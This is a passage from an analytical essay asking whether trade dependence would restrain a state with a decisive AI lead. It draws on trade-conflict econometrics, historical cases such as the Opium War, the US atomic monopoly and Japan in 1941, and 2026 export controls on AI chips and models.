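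In the United States, a few people might be able to make the decision before voters or companies could object. Presidents have ordered air strikes on Libya, Syria and Iran without prior approval from Congress, and their lawyers have argued that such operations did not require it. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of covert action to eight congressional leaders. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state, but warn that the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems that ended within hours would fall outside that definition.

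## What states with large leads over their trading partners have done

No state has yet held a decisive lead in AI, so the evidence on how such a state would behave is indirect. It comes from economists' measurements of how trade affects conflict between ordinary countries, from a few past states that were far ahead of their trading partners in weapons or industry, and from recent restrictions on AI technology exports, which the United States and China both imposed at some commercial cost.

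### Trade and conflict between ordinary countries

It is hard to tell whether trade prevents conflict, because friendly countries trade more anyway and governments that expect a war may cut their trade beforehand. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, address this problem using data on air transport from 1962 to 2014. Long-range jets and dedicated freighters made air cargo much cheaper in this period, which helped trade between some pairs of countries far more than others. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, co-written by one of the study's authors, gives the example of Lithuania and Iraq, which are 14,000 kilometres apart by sea but less than 3,000 by air. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aviation did little for their trade.

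The method has three steps:

1. Compare the air route between two countries with the sea route.
2. Estimate how much extra trade the pairs with the largest shortcuts gained as aviation improved.
3. Check whether conflict between those pairs also fell by more than it did between others.

Governments don't choose the shape of their coastlines, so politics can't easily explain the extra trade. Feng and colleagues find the same result using the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

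They estimate that doubling the trade between two countries lowers the chance of military conflict between them by about 30 per cent, for example from 1 per cent a year to 0.7 per cent. The conflicts that still happen are less intense, and governments become less likely to see each other as strategic rivals. This is the best evidence so far that trade itself restrains states, but cheaper flights also carried tourists, students and diplomats. If these contacts reduced hostility, some of the estimated effect would be due to them rather than to trade.

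The 30 per cent estimate can't be applied to a state near dominance, because it describes average pairs of countries with ordinary disputes, and the data contain few states near dominance, if any. In the earlier example, with other losses of 20 and a trade loss of 5, doubling the trade loss to 10 raises the gain that would justify an attack from 25 to 30. If trade prevents conflict only by adding to the losses, a 30 per cent fall in conflict means that three in ten of the conflicts would have had expected gains between 25 and 30. A leader that expected to gain 60 would attack whether the trade loss was 5 or 10.

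Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, finds a smaller effect that depends on the political regimes of the two countries. In data from 1976 to 2014, two given countries were in a dispute in only 0.44 per cent of observations. Between democracies, doubling trade is associated with a risk of dispute 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly a tenth of the average risk. The effect is about a quarter as large between a democracy and an authoritarian state, and it disappears between two authoritarian states. Ito's explanation is that voters can punish a government that goes to war with an important trading partner, while an authoritarian government has less to fear.

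If Ito is right, trade would do little to restrain an authoritarian AI leader, or a democratic one that faced an authoritarian rival. But this is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' finding that China and Myanmar were among the countries where trade reduced the risk most. Their method also deals better with reverse causation. Ito tried a similar approach, using the instruments from an earlier study by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, but found errors in the calculation of one and abandoned the approach when the corrected version gave no clear result. Ito instead compares the same pairs of countries over time and checks whether more trade in one year is followed by fewer disputes in the next.

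Ito also finds that as one country's GDP grows relative to another's, it becomes more likely to use force against it. By Ito's estimates, a tenfold rise in the ratio would add about 0.15 percentage points to the yearly chance of force, while doubling trade would subtract only about 0.01 points, even between democracies. Few pairs of countries have seen their relative size change tenfold, so the first figure is a large extrapolation. Disputes are also rarer between countries that supply each other's exporters with parts and materials, at least if both are democracies. This kind of trade links the United States to Dutch and Taiwanese chip firms.

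Having many other partners may weaken the restraint. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig found in 2008 that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely if they traded more with everyone else, because each then had less to lose from a break with the other. Ito reproduces this result with trade data from the year of the dispute, but not with data from four years earlier, which the original study relied on.

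An AI leader's partners have to worry more about economic coercion than about military conflict. Aizenman and colleagues find that governments have steadily replaced military confrontation with economic coercion over the past decade, and that the trade-weighted share of hostility involving sanctions has nearly doubled. So trade might reduce the number of wars while giving governments another way to put pressure on each other.

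*Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe* uses changes in winds and tropical storms to isolate the effect of trade with the Americas between the mid-seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries. The growth of this trade lowered the chance that a conflict would begin within Europe by about 19 per cent, from 2.3 to 1.9 per cent, partly because European states did not want to lose the trade. But trade made them more cautious only towards rivals of similar strength. The same states were conquering American peoples and shipping enslaved Africans across the ocean to produce the goods, and neither group could resist them.

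### Britain and China, 1839–1842

Britain's war with China is the clearest historical case of a state with superior technology coercing a trading partner it depended on. China's economy was still several times as large as Britain's, so the lead was mainly military. Britain's steamships could move up rivers against wind and current, and its guns outranged those of the Chinese coastal forts.

Britain had a lot of trade to lose. Nearly all of its tea came from China, and the duty on tea brought in almost a tenth of the government's revenue. British merchants paid for much of the tea by selling Indian opium, which China had banned. In 1839 the Chinese commissioner Lin Zexu confiscated more than 20,000 chests of opium at Canton. Britain sent a fleet, which captured a series of ports and by 1842 was threatening Nanjing.

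The Treaty of Nanjing gave Britain Hong Kong, access to five ports, and 21 million silver dollars. It also ended the monopoly of the Canton merchants through whom foreigners had to trade. The payment was worth only about 1 per cent of a year's British output, so Britain's main gain was access to Chinese customers.

Britain risked its tea supply but never entirely lost it. American merchants carried goods to and from Canton for British firms, and direct trade resumed there during a truce in 1841. The fighting killed few British troops, though disease killed many more. In the inequality, *p* was high and *K* and *L* were low, so a small gain was enough. The House of Commons came close to condemning the war, but the government survived by nine votes.

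Britain's use of force against China counts against the view that dependence on a partner restrains a stronger state. Britain had no other large source of tea, and it used force partly because the trade was so valuable. China then had to accept more trade than before, which supports the argument that partners may keep trading after coercion. The case does not support the argument that a leader becomes so rich that trade stops mattering, since Britain would have had much less reason to fight if trade with China had been negligible.

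An AI leader might likewise use threats to open markets, for example by demanding that partners buy its AI services or drop rules that exclude them. Partners would lose control over the terms of their trade, but trade might increase.

### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States ended the Second World War with about half of the world's industrial production, and for four years it was the only country with atomic bombs. It did not use them to destroy Soviet power or to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bombs, although some prominent people, including Bertrand Russell, proposed something of the kind.

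Lost trade with the Soviet Union can't explain this restraint, because the Soviet Union bought less than 1 per cent of American exports in 1948. Western Europe bought about a third, and the Soviet army might have occupied it in a war. But American aid paid for many of those purchases, and losing Western Europe to Soviet rule would have been much worse than losing its trade.

A low chance of success better explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. It had 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In 1949 a group of senior officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that it would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself force a surrender. Under strong pressure from soldiers and their families to bring the troops home, the United States had also cut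 its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years of the war, which left too few troops to occupy the Soviet Union.

Values also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. NSC 68, a paper that American officials wrote for President Truman in 1950, rejected a preventive war both because it would probably not force the Soviet Union to give in and because many Americans would find it morally repugnant. Officials who already expected an attack to fail never had to decide whether they would reject one on moral grounds alone. Officials had also expected the American nuclear monopoly to last longer. The CIA's best guess was that the Soviet Union would first test an atomic bomb in 1953, but it did so in August 1949.

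This makes the case ambiguous. It shows that a state can have an unprecedented weapon and the world's largest economy without trying to dominate its main rival. But the United States never had a decisive lead in the sense used here, because it could not have disarmed the Soviet Union or protected Western Europe. An AI leader that could do the equivalent would be more tempted to dominate its rivals than Truman was.

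American treatment of Britain is more relevant to the question about partners. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue to collaborate fully on atomic energy after the war. In August 1946 the United States passed a law that ended almost all of this cooperation. The agreement was secret, and most members of Congress did not know that the law would break it.

Britain did not cut trade when the United States ended atomic cooperation. It depended on American goods, and only weeks earlier Congress had approved a $3.75 billion loan that it badly needed. The loan required Britain to make the pound freely convertible into dollars within a year, and the attempt to do so in 1947 led to a financial crisis. Britain instead built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The United States had abandoned a close partner over the most important technology of the time and lost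 almost no trade. It acted to keep a secret, not to extract wealth from Britain, but the case shows how little a dependent partner may be able to do about a broken promise.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States was Copeland's most detailed example of a dependent state going to war. Bonfatti and O'Rourke's *Growth, Import Dependence, and War* presents a formal model that helps explain why the danger of such a war can grow over time. The model has a leader, a faster-growing follower, and a third country that sells raw materials. In each period the leader and the follower divide something they both want, either by agreement or by war. War destroys part of its value, but the winner keeps the rest permanently. As in the work of Fearon and Powell, neither side can commit to a future division.

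If the follower can keep importing during a war, its growth makes it stronger over time. It then has no reason to start a war, although the leader may attack before it catches up. This may change if the leader can blockade the follower. The figures below illustrate this for a follower that needs one unit of raw materials per unit of output.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's output | 100 | 110 |
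| Follower's output in peace | 50 | 60 |
| Follower's own raw materials | 40 | 40 |
| Follower's output under blockade | 40 | 40 |
| Follower's output under blockade, relative to the leader's | 40% | 36% |

The follower's output rises from 50 to 55 per cent of the leader's in peacetime, but it would be falling behind in a war. The share of its output that a blockade would remove also rises, from a fifth to a third. The follower therefore has two reasons to fight now instead of later. It might also attack the country that supplies its raw materials, so that a blockade would no longer hurt it.

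Japan's industrial output grew by 6.7 per cent a year between 1920 and 1938, compared with 1.2 per cent in the United States, where the Depression held growth down. On the eve of the war, Japan produced only a fifth of the crude oil it used and a sixth of the iron ore, and in 1936 two-thirds of its oil came from the United States. A group of officers concluded that Japan would be safe only if it could supply itself. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the rest of China in 1937, but the war in China increased its need for Western materials.

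The United States had a much larger economy than Japan and relatively little trade to lose, since Japan bought only about 6 per cent of American exports in 1940. It banned sales of scrap iron and aviation fuel to Japan, then cut off oil in July 1941. Roosevelt had not intended a complete oil embargo, but the officials who carried out the policy made it complete. Japan's leaders could have given up their conquests, but they took the shortage as a reason to go to war at once, because they expected to become weaker as their stocks ran down.

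The embargo cost American exporters little, but the war that followed killed more than 100,000 Americans in the Pacific, so a small *L* came with a large *K*. Bonfatti and O'Rourke find that a leader may do better to give up its ability to blockade unless the follower is catching up too quickly. In that case, the leader will want to keep that ability, as Britain did in its naval rivalry with Germany before 1914.

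Japan's case does not support the claim that trade keeps the peace. Bonfatti and O'Rourke stress that their mechanism was one cause among many, and that wars of this kind are too rare to test statistically. The case also applies best to a follower with a strong military. Taiwan and the Netherlands could not respond to American coercion as Japan did, although China might if it came to see its lack of advanced chips as a permanent and growing weakness.

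Bonfatti and O'Rourke also apply the model to Germany, which attacked a supplier that was still delivering. In 1940, the Soviet Union supplied 34 per cent of Germany's oil and 74 per cent of its imported phosphates. Hitler wanted to own these resources instead of buying them from an enemy, and invaded the next year. Trade did not restrain him, and the invasion left Germany worse off. He had badly overestimated his chance of success, and an AI leader with untested weapons could make the same mistake.

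### American controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, citing national security. Much of the commercial cost has fallen on Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips.

In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of these chips that quarter before the rule took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. According to Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025), the company expected to lose a further $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Jander's *NVIDIA Posts Solid Results Despite China Ban* (2025) reports that Nvidia's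 managers put the whole Chinese market now closed to it at $50 billion.

These sums are large for a company, but even $50 billion a year would be less than 0.2 per cent of a $30 trillion economy. Some of the chips could also go to other customers. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was still 69 per cent higher than a year earlier.

Commercial pressure seems to have changed US policy on chip exports to China for a time. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 Washington relaxed its licensing policy. The government also took a share of the proceeds through a 25 per cent tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their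 way to China. The effect of the lobbying is hard to separate from that of the wider bargaining with Beijing, which included the dispute over rare earths.

By then China was less willing to buy. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, and in November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2 per cent of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion, which had more than doubled in a year. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why. The AI boom had made these sales a small part of Nvidia's business, much as the argument about growth and trade losses predicts, although the company would presumably have sold far more to China without the restrictions on both sides.

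Washington tightened its controls again the same month. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres outside China now need a licence for American chips if they will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States or has an American parent company. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through third countries.

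The five countries are trading partners, not military rivals, and an American policy aimed at China also harms them. They could turn to Chinese suppliers. Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quote an industry expert who argues that many uses of AI don't need high-end chips. If the expert is right, these partners have an alternative for everyday work but not for training the largest models.

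Washington is giving up sales to preserve its lead. It has not exploited a decisive lead by using the controls to take wealth from the countries it denies chips to. The episode shows that an American government will accept some loss of trade for security. The loss is less than 0.2 per cent of output, though, and a government willing to accept that might still refuse to give up 5 per cent.

### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

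The United States has also briefly cut off allies from American AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department banned anyone who was not an American national from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two new Anthropic models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and people working on cyber defence for partner countries. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all users. Lawfare notes that the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

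The government said it was concerned about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the risk was no greater than with models already on the market, and objected to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that security may not have been the real reason, since the administration had been feuding with the company for almost a year over limits on military uses of its models.

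Washington allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions a few days later. Anthropic therefore lost less than three weeks of sales of these models, or at most about 6 per cent of a year's sales. Losing customers permanently could easily cost more. If one in ten left, the company would lose as much within seven months. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the message to foreign buyers as a warning not to build their future on American AI.

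It is unclear whether this commercial risk led to the reversal. Washington dropped the ban quickly but kept control over releases. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework the administration reportedly completed in August is voluntary in name only.

The ban is a better parallel for abandoning partners than the chip controls are. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the ban applied to close allies, many of which already relied on Mythos for cybersecurity, while the administration was loosening its chip controls on China. The allies lost access overnight and had no obvious way to retaliate. Washington asked for nothing in return for restoring access, so the ban was not coercion. But a leader could use the same power to win concessions, and the June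 2026 ban gives partners a reason to keep another supplier.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

China's proposed controls give up less revenue. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export it would prohibit or restrict. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve the military, the government or critical infrastructure.

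But foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), this could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. These companies would therefore lose few sales of AI services under the draft controls, although the controls could make it harder to install restricted models on foreign customers' own computers.

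The design is consistent with a government that wants to protect both its secrets and its exports, but it doesn't show which the government would give up if it had to choose. It may face that choice later. In July, before publishing the draft, Chinese authorities talked with several companies about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. China is also behind the United States in frontier AI, so it has more reason to court foreign customers than a country with a secure lead would.
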